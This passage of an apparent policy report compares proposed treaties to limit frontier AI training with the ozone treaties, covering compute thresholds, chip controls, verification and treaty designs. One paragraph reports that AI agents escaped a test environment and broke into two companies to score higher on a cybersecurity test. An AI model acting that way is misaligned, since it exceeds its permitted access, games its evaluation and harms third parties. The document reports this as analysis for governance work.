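A few companies, nearly all American or Chinese, train the most capable models. The supply of chips is even more concentrated. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips, using lithography machines that only ASML in the Netherlands sells. Scholefield and colleagues quote researchers who call computing power "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable", a description that would also have fit CFCs.

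The main complication is open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can download, run and modify them. The best are some months behind the leading closed models. A government cannot recall a file that thousands of people have copied the way it can close a CFC factory. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, both open-weight, took roughly 4 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, by the estimates that Scher and colleagues use. Their draft treaty would ban new training at that scale, but both models will remain available regardless of what states sign.

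Distillation, training a model on a stronger model's outputs, also helps followers catch up. AI companies disagree about how far to restrict distillation and open-weight models. Anthropic did not sign a statement on open-weight models that others in the industry supported in the summer of 2026 (Willison, 2026). Amodei called for a crackdown on large-scale distillation but wrote that Anthropic had never sought a ban on open-weight models.

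Regulators would need to monitor only a few companies to enforce an agreement on new frontier training, at least for now, but millions of people to enforce one on the use of existing models.

### No substitute for a better model

A government that gives up a more capable AI model cannot buy a substitute that does the same work, whereas companies that gave up CFCs could buy another refrigerant.

Existing models are the nearest thing to a substitute for more advanced ones. Scher and colleagues would leave them in use, and many hospitals and ministries would probably gain more from learning to use today's models well than from getting better ones next year. So for medicine or office work, a cap on training might delay new benefits while removing few existing ones.

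This is less reassuring for armies, intelligence services and AI companies, because much of AI's value to them comes from being ahead of rivals. A model that finds flaws in software is worth much less to its owner if a rival has a better one. An equal cap on everyone would reduce this problem, because no state would fall behind by obeying it. The lack of a substitute therefore matters most when states doubt that their rivals will comply.

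### DuPont and the AI companies

On 28 July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories on the first day, including Amodei, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and 1,324 by early August. The signatories asked the American government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026), but they did not ask for a limit. In a statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI endorsed the idea that the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future".

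This is close to DuPont's position in September 1986, when it supported international limits in principle but not a deep cut. Amodei's later proposals, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), go further. He wants legislation requiring risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators working inside companies, and a speed limit on AI systems that help build their successors. He also includes the broader principle of pacing frontier development. AI leaders have also been franker about the danger than DuPont, which was still disputing the case for deep cuts in early 1988. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all called for strict limits on the same day.

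However, DuPont had much less to lose than Anthropic does. CFCs brought in only a few per cent of DuPont's revenue, and it could hope to sell the replacements, whereas models are almost all of Anthropic's business. Amodei also rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. An AI company can favour slower progress without agreeing to stop at any particular level.

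DuPont also expected American regulation that might not apply to its competitors abroad. AI companies face less of that pressure, but it may be growing. ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that neither President Trump nor Congress was in a hurry to act. Legislation has largely stalled, but Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects this to change when Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027. Some executives who backed deregulation already call Trump's improvised controls worse than anything President Biden proposed, according to *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026). They could come to prefer a predictable law, much as American CFC makers came to prefer a treaty.

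David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). He was charging that large companies seek rules that they can afford to follow but smaller rivals cannot. The charge deserves to be taken seriously, because audits and resident evaluators would cost a company of Anthropic's size relatively little, and Amodei's proposed crackdown on distillation would hold back Anthropic's cheapest competitors. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that his proposals have been poorly received outside his company.

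On the other hand, a wait before a new model helps build the next one would most burden whoever has the strongest model. The signatories of the July statement also include many employees who don't obviously gain from regulation. One of them vouched for the sincerity of every signatory he knew (O'Callahan, 2026, *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*). Sacks has also asked why companies need the government's permission to slow down (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*). They don't, but each faces the prisoners' dilemma, and Anthropic's 14 days suggest what a company will do without a rule that binds its competitors.

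A company can sincerely worry about a danger and still profit from the rules against it. American CFC producers profited from the Montreal Protocol, and the treaty worked. It matters more whether a treaty's proposed rules would also constrain the strongest companies, and the speed limit would constrain them.

### Chip controls and the ozone trade ban

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China for several years. Chinese companies responded partly by renting chips in other countries. To stop that, officials have to control who uses a chip as well as who buys it.

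The ozone parties gave up a similar step, a ban on goods made with CFCs but not containing them, as unworkable. Likewise, a trained model shows no trace of the chips used to train it. But officials can ask a data centre who its customers are, so a limit on renting chips may be easier to apply.

Chip controls have a serious weakness as treaty leverage that the ozone ban lacked. A country could escape the ozone ban by accepting the protocol's limits. No Chinese policy on AI safety would lift the American chip controls, because their purpose is to keep China behind, so they do not penalize China for staying outside an agreement. The United States also accepts no limit on its own training in return.

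The American government's Baruch Plan of 1946 proposed that an international body control all dangerous nuclear activity. Hatz reports that Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) concluded that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. They expect rivals to see any AI plan that locks in one country's lead the same way.

The controls could become more like the ozone ban. Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" proposal, which Hatz also covers, would have member states regulate their own frontier developers, share the benefits of AI widely and restrict chips to countries that stay out. This would influence other countries only if the states that control the supply obeyed the same limits and promised chips to any country that accepted them. Amodei wants to keep the export controls and also seek coordination with China on safety. That may be possible, but the United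 States would be withholding what China most wants.

Even a fair version would work better on some countries than on others. India and the Gulf states have to import advanced chips, so the threat of losing them could matter a great deal. China makes its own, though fewer and less capable ones. The ozone ban was also uneven, and money compensated for this.

A ban on chips would also take longer to hurt than a ban on CFCs. A refrigerator factory cut off from CFCs soon runs out, while a data centre cut off from new chips can use its old ones for years. Each new restriction also gives China more reason to build up its own chip industry, after which threatening to cut off its supply would no longer work.

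There is little doubt that the United States is willing to impose the controls. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, loses sales because of them, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has opposed Amodei on China all year (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Pacing 2.0*). The government imposed them anyway. In Barrett's terms, the threat is credible, but no agreement includes it.

### What outsiders can check

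Large training runs need thousands of specialised chips in one place, which use a lot of electricity. Governments can look for them in sales records, power consumption and satellite images. They can then estimate the largest run that a site could have carried out:

$$\text{FLOP} = n \times s \times u \times t$$

Here *n* is the number of chips, *s* is the number of operations each can perform per second, *u* is the share of that capacity in use and *t* is the time in seconds. The table assumes that each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, about as many as Nvidia's H100 of 2022, and runs at 40 per cent of capacity. It shows how many chips would be needed to reach various thresholds in 100 days, and how much power they would draw at 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling.

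| Threshold (FLOP) | Who set or proposed it, and what it triggers | Chips for a 100-day run | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | Scher and colleagues: approval and monitoring | 3 | 4 kW |
| 10²⁴ | Scher and colleagues: prohibition | 290 | 0.4 MW |
| 10²⁵ | EU AI Act: extra duties for developers | 2,900 | 4 MW |
| 10²⁶ | US executive order of 2023, since revoked: reporting | 29,000 | 40 MW |

Inspectors would have little trouble finding 29,000 chips, but they could easily miss 290, which would fit in an ordinary office building. Newer chips are faster, so a developer needs fewer of them. A strict cap is therefore much harder to police than a loose one, so Scher and colleagues propose that states gather existing chips into monitored sites and track every new one from the factory.

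After locating the chips, an outsider without equipment or inspectors on site still cannot reliably tell whether they are training new models or running old ones, because the same hardware does both. Research is even harder to observe. A few people with modest computers may be enough to develop a better training method, which can make a cap obsolete. Scher and colleagues would rely on interviews and whistleblowers to detect banned research. A secret training run releases nothing comparable to the illegal CFC-11 that air monitoring eventually exposed.

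Judging a finished model is difficult even with full access to it. Scholefield and colleagues call model testing an immature science. Small changes in a test's wording can change the result, and testers cannot foresee every way a model might do harm. The UK's AI Security Institute has stated that its tests cannot certify a system as safe. High scores on tests of dangerous knowledge are also harder to interpret than low ones. A model that cannot answer hard biology questions probably cannot help anyone build a biological weapon, but one that answers them well may still be of no use to an amateur.

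Outsiders have recently gained more access to Anthropic, a leading developer. In October 2026 it agreed to an independent assessment by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and evaluators now work inside the company. But this access depends on Anthropic's consent, and a foreign government would probably not accept the findings of evaluators chosen by a rival country's company as proof. It would want its own inspectors, who might also learn the rival's secrets. Jeffrey Ding's study of nuclear safety cooperation, summarised by Hatz, found that sharing complex safety technology required a high degree of trust because it carried the same risk.

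### Paying the states that lose

The ozone fund could pay China to stop making CFCs, but the losses from a cap on AI would be much larger and harder to calculate. The United States would give up its lead, and China its chance to overtake. Scher and colleagues accept that their plan would also hurt the AI industry and financial markets. A fund could cover lost sales, but it could not compensate a great power for a military advantage that it thinks it could have won.

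Smaller countries would be easier to satisfy, because few of them expect to train a frontier model. But they could lose access to models trained elsewhere. Scher and colleagues suggest offering members security and the use of AI infrastructure for permitted purposes, which resembles the benefit-sharing in O'Keefe's plan. Such an offer could bring in many countries quite cheaply. No government has yet made one as part of a binding agreement to limit training.

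### Disagreement about the harm

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, had escaped from a closed test environment. The agents reached the open internet and broke into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to try to score higher on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive and a longtime supporter of fast progress, said afterwards that the world might have to slow AI development to give society time to adapt.

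Like the ozone hole, the break-in was alarming and hard to dismiss, but negotiators could not derive a limit from it. Scher and colleagues concede that nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model. In 1987 ozone modellers could at least agree on what different cuts would achieve, whereas AI researchers have no models that predict what a limit of 10²⁴ or 10²⁶ FLOP would achieve.

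Governments do have a shared scientific assessment. The *International AI Safety Report*, which the British government published in January 2025 with contributions from 33 countries, covers misuse of AI and the possibility that humans lose control of it. It mainly records disagreement about loss of control. Some experts think it could lead to the "marginalisation or extinction of humanity", while others consider this unlikely or remote. Respondents to a 2023 survey cited by Scher and colleagues were similarly divided, with 38 per cent giving at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome from AI that outperforms people at every task.

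*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) cites a database of more than 1,000 incidents, including car crashes and biased hiring. These harms are real, but they do not settle the case for a cap on training, which is meant to prevent something much worse that has not happened. Sacks, a senior adviser in the world's leading AI power, rejects the main argument for a treaty. He told CBS News that fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

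Disagreement need not prevent limits, since governments limited CFCs without proof of harm. But the Clean Air Act already required American officials to act before harm was proven, and no comparable American law covers frontier AI. Supporters of a cap also have a harder case to make, because they can't sensibly wait for certainty about extinction when proof would come only if the pessimists are right, and then too late to act on.

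### Talks without a mandate

At their September 2026 summit, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and to open a channel for reporting serious incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a ChinaTechNews report, quotes both governments' statements, which are almost identical except that the American one uses Trump's preferred term, "Super Intelligence", where the Chinese one uses "AI". Neither side committed to drafting anything, and *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal agreement on AI.

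Even the incident channel is vague. Berkowitz reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that nobody had explained which incidents would count or what each side would have to disclose. Days after the summit, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety and announced a voluntary accord with the leaders of six American technology companies (*Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, The Star, 2026).

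The dialogue may still become useful. By 12 November the two governments were developing the channel and planning to exchange methods for testing advanced models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents*. European states began their work on acid rain similarly, with a joint measurement programme and no limits on emissions. If American and Chinese testers came to trust the same methods, that would remove one obstacle to a limit, but the governments would still need a mandate and a date. A voting rule would help little at this stage, because either side can refuse a two-party agreement.

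The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons suggests how Washington and Beijing might change their minds. According to Hatz's summary, Boudreaux and colleagues think the treaty became possible only when both superpowers were vulnerable to each other and saw a common interest in keeping nuclear weapons from others. Washington and Beijing could come to see AI that way, particularly after a serious accident, but they have less reason to while each hopes to win.

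### A convention signed in 2027

Suppose governments adopted a framework convention on AI on 1 July 2027 and then moved at the pace of earlier treaties. The table applies the intervals of the first protocol listed for each of the five best-known conventions.

| If AI followed | Protocol adopted | Protocol in force | First dated limit or duty applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone | End of 2029 | 2031 | 2031 |
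| Air pollution | 2033 | 2035 | 2041 |
| Climate | 2033 | 2040 | 2043 |
| Biodiversity | 2035 | 2038 | No dated limit |
| Tobacco | End of 2036 | 2042 | 2047 |
| **Median** | **2033** | **2038** | |

These dates are optimistic in one way, because they leave out every convention that never produced a protocol.

AI moves much faster. In 2025 METR reported that the length of the software tasks that models could complete with a 50% success rate had doubled about every seven months since 2019. If that pace continued, a model able to do a day's work in July 2027 would have successors able to do about seven months' work by the ozone date of late 2031, and about three years' work by the median adoption date of 2033. This extrapolates far beyond anything METR measured, and progress could slow or speed up. According to The Straits Times, METR found in November 2026 that AI help had nearly doubled the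 rate at which Anthropic's models improved.

Amodei does not think models can yet build their successors without human help, but he expects they may be able to soon. Scher and colleagues cite independent experts whose median dates for automating AI research range from 2028 to 2033. A protocol that entered into force in 2038 would come five years after the latest of these dates.

A fixed compute threshold would also become weaker every year, because better training methods produce a more capable model from the same amount of computation. Scholefield and colleagues report a proposal by Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler to revise thresholds as often as "every couple of months". The Montreal adjustment procedure, the fastest binding method in the treaties examined here, normally takes at least a year. An AI treaty would need to let a technical body change the threshold between meetings, so states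 would have to accept future limits they had not seen.

Governments can act faster when they are frightened. They adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents five months after the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, and it entered into force a month later. But it only required them to warn each other, which is what the United States and China are now discussing for AI. Governments can also put dated duties in the first treaty instead of leaving them to a protocol. On the tobacco convention's timetable, a treaty adopted in July 2027 would enter into force in early 2029, and its first deadline, which in the tobacco convention was for package warnings, would fall in 2032. That would save years if the main states were willing to accept limits from the start.

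Delay made ozone limits easier to accept because it brought better evidence and better substitutes. More evidence about AI may also bring governments closer together, but Scher and colleagues expect chips to spread and the supply chain to loosen over time, which would make a cap harder to verify and chip controls less useful as leverage. The marks below are for a cap on frontier training as of early December 2026.

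| Condition | Frontier AI | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Gains from acting alone | Absent | A lone pause buys months, though security measures pay for themselves |
| Few producers | Present | Few developers and chipmakers, but open-weight models follow months behind |
| Available substitutes | Absent | Existing models are useful but do not keep a state ahead of its rivals |
| Costly non-participation | Partly present | Chip controls hurt, but joining an agreement would not lift them |
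| Visible compliance | Partly present | Large sites are visible; small runs, research and model behaviour mostly are not |
| Compensation for losers | Absent | No fund exists, and money cannot replace a military lead |
| Shared assessment of harm | Disputed | Experts and governments disagree about the gravest risks |
| Mandate, deadline, no veto | Absent | The United States and China have agreed only to exchange views and report incidents |

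## Existing and proposed framework treaties for AI

The Council of Europe adopted a framework treaty on AI in 2024, but it sets no limits on frontier models and largely exempts the research that produces them. Researchers have proposed stricter treaties, some of which would set limits in the initial treaty while others would leave them to protocols. As of December 2026, governments were not negotiating any of these proposals.

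### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU. CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024) reports that the Council adopted the treaty on 17 May 2024 and that states outside Europe can join. Each party must ensure that the use of AI is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It must adopt measures on transparency, accountability, discrimination and privacy, give people a remedy when AI violates their rights, and assess and reduce risks. It must also consider whether some uses need a moratorium or ban, but it decides this for itself. The clearest duty with a deadline is to report to the COP within two years of joining.

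These duties are about as loose as the Vienna Convention's duty to take "appropriate measures". The treaty is a framework mainly in the sense that each party fills in the details through its own laws.

The convention applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, a party need only "address" the risks, either by applying the convention's principles to those companies or by taking other measures. One government could therefore pass a strict law while another relied mostly on guidance, and both could claim to comply.

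The treaty does not cover national defence, and a party need not apply it to activities that protect its national security. It also exempts research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Companies train frontier models before anyone can use them, so the convention barely covers the stage that a training cap would govern.

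The United States, Britain and the EU were among the ten signatories when the Council of Europe's AI treaty opened for signature in September 2024, according to Irish Tech News' *Council of Europe first ever global treaty on AI*. Canada and Japan signed in February 2025. China took no part in the negotiations, so it could join only by invitation, and any existing party could block the invitation.

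The EU ratified the convention on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The convention enters into force at least three months after five parties have ratified it, including at least three Council members, according to the encyclopedia article *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The EU counts towards the five but not the three because it is not a Council member. In mid-June 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed the EU's ratification but no date of entry into force. The convention can therefore be in force in December 2026 only if the fifth ratification arrived by the end of August. Otherwise, it is still not binding on anyone more than two years after it opened for signature.

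The AI convention has no article on protocols, but its Conference of the Parties can consider supplementing it. The Council of Europe's 2001 cybercrime convention has a similar clause, and the Council has added two protocols to it. A protocol on catastrophic risk is therefore legally possible, and as a separate treaty it could cover the research and defence work that the AI convention leaves out. But China would be absent at the start, and the Council has little experience of arms control. Amending the AI convention would be harder, because every party must accept an amendment before it enters into force.

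### Nine possible protocols

*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024) proposes a convention with three aims: sharing the benefits of AI, reducing its global risks, and making legitimate decisions about the most powerful systems. It lists nine possible protocols, on subjects from access to AI to its military use. The protocol on public safety and security would come first, and the paper recommends that governments adopt it as soon as possible.

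The safety protocol could sort AI systems into four tiers. The lowest tier would need no international rules. Developers of second-tier systems would need a licence based on common safety standards. Only a joint international laboratory could build and run third-tier systems. States would prohibit the fourth tier, the most dangerous systems, until adequate safeguards existed. A council would make political decisions, a commission would advise on the science, and an agency would set standards and monitor compliance.

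Because the tiers depend on judgements of risk, nobody could identify a breach until the agency had assigned systems to tiers. A treaty drafted by Tolga Bilge, which Scholefield and colleagues summarise, has a similar structure but uses numerical limits on training compute. Only a joint laboratory could train a model with more than 10²³ FLOP, and nobody could exceed 2.5 × 10²⁵.

Those limits would be specific binding obligations from the first day, but they would need constant revision. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, governments would have to lower a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP to about 4 × 10²¹ after five years to stop the same kind of model. Over seven years, the time the Kigali Amendment took from proposal to adoption, they would have to lower it by a factor of more than 2,000.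 The risk tiers would not become outdated in this way if the agency kept up.

A core group of states could adopt the safety protocol first and bring in the rest later. Downs's comparison of environmental treaties supports starting with few members and strict terms, but only where the smaller agreement is worth having by itself. A group without the United States and China would license its own companies while most of the leading developers carried on as before.

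Cass-Beggs and colleagues also argue that people will be more willing to promise to share the gains from AI before anyone has made them. They cite the proposed Windfall Clause, under which an AI company would give away its profits above a threshold such as 1 per cent of world output. That threshold is over $1 trillion a year, several times the largest annual profit any company has ever made, so the promise would cost nothing today.

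The pandemic agreement suggests that advance promises are harder to get when those who would probably have to contribute already know who they are. Although nobody can predict where the next outbreak will begin, the countries with large vaccine makers are well known, and disagreement over the terms for sharing vaccines delayed the annex. Advance promises to share the gains from AI may be hard to get for the same reason, since the likely winners are just as easy to identify.

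### The hybrid model

Villalobos and Maas think a framework convention may be the most workable treaty for AI, but warn that it could be as ineffective as many earlier ones. They recommend a hybrid with a wide scope and firm duties where states already agree. According to Scholefield and colleagues' summary, the convention would also list future protocols with timelines for negotiating them, create an institution to verify compliance, and offer states market access and a share of the benefits for joining.

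The tobacco convention, with its deadlines for warnings and advertising bans, is the best evidence for putting firm duties in the first treaty. But its negotiators wrote firm rules only where governments could accept them, so it has no firm rule on tax. An AI treaty negotiated the same way today might include a firm duty to report serious incidents but only a vague duty on training.

Lists of future protocols have a much weaker record under the tobacco convention, where governments discussed several protocols and have adopted only one. The Berlin Mandate worked better because it required governments to negotiate one instrument by a set date. Villalobos and Maas's timelines would help most if they included the same requirement, though a treaty can oblige states only to negotiate, not to agree.

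Trade restrictions and the fund helped bring states that had stayed out into the ozone treaties, which supports linking benefits to compliance. Robert Trager and colleagues have proposed something similar for AI, which Scholefield and colleagues also describe. An international organisation would certify states that met its standards, and certified states would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. This could work well on countries that import chips and models, but it would put less pressure on the United States, which supplies most of what those countries want.

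### A draft with the limits already in it

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to prevent superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans at every mental task). Their November 2025 draft would ban new training above 10²⁴ FLOP. It would also limit further training of existing models to 10²³ FLOP, which would catch some attempts to improve open-weight models after a ban.

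The draft's deadlines are much shorter than those in the ozone treaties. The Montreal Protocol's first limit applied six months after the protocol entered into force. Under the draft, authorities would start monitoring every cluster with more computing power than 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips on the first day. The threshold would fall to 1,000 chips by day 10, 100 by day 100, and 16 after two years. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025.

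The draft also has the fastest procedure for changing limits. A technical body would run the system, and its director could change a threshold immediately if waiting posed a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless an executive council approved it. The council would begin with two members, the United States and China, each with a veto. The council could also amend the treaty, and its amendments would bind every party without ratification.

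The draft gives two governments more power over the other parties than any ozone rule does. Developing countries can together block an adjustment under the Montreal Protocol, but under the draft they could only make recommendations. A party that disliked the result and wanted to withdraw would have to give 12 months' notice, then hand over or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. The draft also allows parties to take "Protective Actions", including military strikes as a last resort, against any state or company that tries to build superintelligence. Many governments would probably refuse these terms unless they already shared the drafters' view of the danger.

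The two vetoes would also let the United States or China block an inspection of a suspicious site on its own territory, because such inspections require the council's consensus. Either could block a finding that it had broken the treaty, too. Inspectors would still watch the declared sites, but in a dispute over a hidden site, each government would have to rely on threats and its own intelligence from satellites and spies, much as it would without a treaty.

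### A treaty that stops training only after a failed test

Scholefield and colleagues propose a milder, conditional treaty that would let developers keep training larger models unless evaluators found the risk unacceptable. Government AI safety institutes would set a computing threshold and test models above it during development. If an institute found a model's risk unacceptable, its government would have to make sure the developer paused. Developers would also undergo audits of their security and risk management, and cloud companies would report how much computing power their customers used. The rules would ideally cover military models too.

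The duty to submit a model for testing is specific enough that others can find out whether the tests took place. The duty to pause is vaguer, because it depends on what "unacceptable" means. This vagueness could help get the treaty signed, since governments that think the danger is exaggerated and governments that fear the worst can both expect the tests to support their view. They would then have the same argument again when a test first produced an alarming result.

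Each institute would probably test mainly its own country's companies, because foreign testers would struggle to get access and security clearance, so other states would have to trust its findings. An institute that stopped a leading national company would also give foreign rivals an advantage, so it would face pressure to find the risk acceptable. The Kyoto Protocol avoided some of this by having outside experts check each country's emission figures. A similar arrangement for AI would need foreign inspectors inside the companies, which governments have been far less willing to accept.

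### How a limit on AI would end

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examined the exit terms of earlier treaties on weapons, warships, the ozone layer and the climate. None of these treaties defined the conditions under which it would have served its purpose and could end. Their exit terms mostly covered what happens when a state wants to leave early. This gap matters more for AI than it did for CFCs, because hardly anyone wanted CFCs back, whereas most supporters of a cap on AI want development to resume once it is safe.

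Finke would reverse the order used for ozone because AI develops so much faster. A cap would take effect at once, and a new organisation would have five years to propose conditions for raising it. The conditions would have to cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If the parties could not agree on them, they could extend the cap by two years or let it end.

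Any party could leave after four months' notice if extraordinary events justified it. Finke chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long. If a state outside the treaty started building one, the members would have time to respond. Scher and colleagues want 12 months to give inspectors time to remove the departing state's chips.

A five-year term would make the cap easier to accept for governments unsure about the risk. But a government that wanted to resume training would only have to reject the proposed conditions and the extension, then wait for the cap to expire. Under the 1987 ozone rules, by contrast, the 50 per cent cut took effect unless a large majority stopped it. Finke also warns that companies expecting the cap to expire could spend the five years preparing to expand. A safer version would keep the cap in place until the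 parties agreed to raise it, but fewer states might sign it.

### A proposal centred on the United Nations

The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) takes a much more gradual approach. It appeared as a research paper a year later. The conference is an international organisation based in China. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the project, and the contributors include Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and several Chinese state institutes.

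The report proposes a platform, mandated by the UN General Assembly, that could set standards and oversee how states apply them. The platform could "gradually establish the compliance obligations of member states" through international conventions. The recommendations include monitoring frontier models, reporting across borders, and emergency plans to suspend risky experiments or halt a model's use, but none contains a numerical limit or a deadline.

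It is more useful as a guide to what Chinese institutions will support in public. They want developing countries to have a real say and to receive technology and money, and they want frontier companies to take on more of the duties. They criticise export controls for undermining cooperation. American proposals often treat chips as leverage over states that refuse to join, whereas the World Internet Conference treats them as a resource to which every country needs fair access. Any treaty that includes both governments would have to settle that difference.

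### One training run under seven texts

Suppose a company plans to train a model with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, five times the level at which EU law imposes extra duties.

| Text | Binding at the start | How limits arise or change | What happens to the training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe | General duties and a dated report | National laws, possibly a protocol | Mostly outside the treaty |
| Cass-Beggs and colleagues | General aims, plus a safety protocol for a core group | An agency applies the risk tiers | Free, licensed, moved to a joint laboratory or banned |
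| Villalobos and Maas | Firm duties where states already agree | Protocols listed in advance | Depends on a later protocol |
| Scholefield and colleagues | Tests and audits above a threshold | Safety institutes revise the threshold | Continues unless testers find unacceptable risk |
| Scher and colleagues | A ban above 10²⁴ FLOP | A technical body, subject to American and Chinese vetoes | Banned, at 50 times the limit |
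| Finke | A cap for five years | Parties agree on conditions for raising it | Banned while the same cap applies |
| World Internet Conference | Nothing yet | Later UN conventions | Depends on a later convention |

Only the drafts by Scher and colleagues and by Finke would certainly stop the run, but they require the most from the governments least ready to accept a limit.

### What current talks are allowed to produce

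In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel assesses evidence without prescribing policy. The Assembly scheduled meetings of the Dialogue for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027, where governments, companies and researchers could compare approaches. Both bodies cover only non-military AI, and neither has a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Unlike a COP, the Dialogue was not established under a treaty and cannot adopt a protocol.

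The panel could still do some of what joint monitoring did for European air pollution, if governments came to accept its account of the risks. But it can assess only the information that companies and states release, whereas the air pollution programme took its own measurements.

The General Assembly could open talks on an AI convention without American consent. It opened the tax negotiations by majority vote over the objections of the United States and a few other countries. As with the tax talks, it could not make the United States take part.

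The United States and China have agreed to a regular dialogue and are developing a channel for reporting serious incidents, but neither the dialogue nor the channel has a mandate to negotiate limits. Scher and colleagues describe steps that could lead from talks like these to their treaty. The first is a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The second is to set up secure channels, yearly confidential reports on the most powerful systems and advance notice of large training runs. Negotiations on limits would start only after that.

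Washington and Beijing have started work on the channel but have not made the promise about cyberattacks. Their clearest shared commitment is older and narrower. In 2024 they agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The talks on autonomous weapons have a drafting task and a date, but the text they produce need not be binding.

### Starting broad, starting strict, or doing both

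The best argument for a broad, weak convention is that governments cannot choose when a crisis will make them willing to act. When American policy and the science of ozone changed, negotiators already had a draft protocol and a conference date. An AI convention could settle definitions, methods for testing models and rules for reporting incidents before anyone agreed to slow AI development. Regular meetings also seem to make a later protocol more likely. The danger is that governments could cite the convention as proof that they had acted, while going a decade or more without agreeing to a limit.

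A small, strict agreement makes sense because so few states matter at first. A halt by the United States and China alone might gain a couple of years, which would arguably be worth having and so meets Downs's condition for starting small. Two governments can also change a limit faster than 190 can.

The landmine ban succeeded by going ahead without the states that refused to join. An AI agreement cannot do that, because the two states it most needs have not agreed to any limit.

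The case for pursuing a broad convention and strict limits at the same time is that they need different members. Most of the world could work on testing and incident reports even if the United States and China refused limits, and a deal between those two would not have to wait for dozens of ratifications. Convention members that later accepted the strict limits could receive chips and access to models in return. Cass-Beggs and colleagues propose a similar design, with a broad convention and a safety protocol that a core group could join first.

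However, the strict agreement would be safer as a separate treaty than as a protocol. Leaving a convention normally means leaving its protocols too, so an American president who disliked a UN convention on AI could end the strict limits by withdrawing from it.

Two sets of talks would also give each government an excuse to delay one of them. The United States could cite its dialogue with China as a reason to keep the UN out of the issue. China could insist on the UN, where many developing countries share its objections to export controls, and put off agreeing to a bilateral limit. To prevent this, supporters of both tracks would need a separate mandate and date for each.
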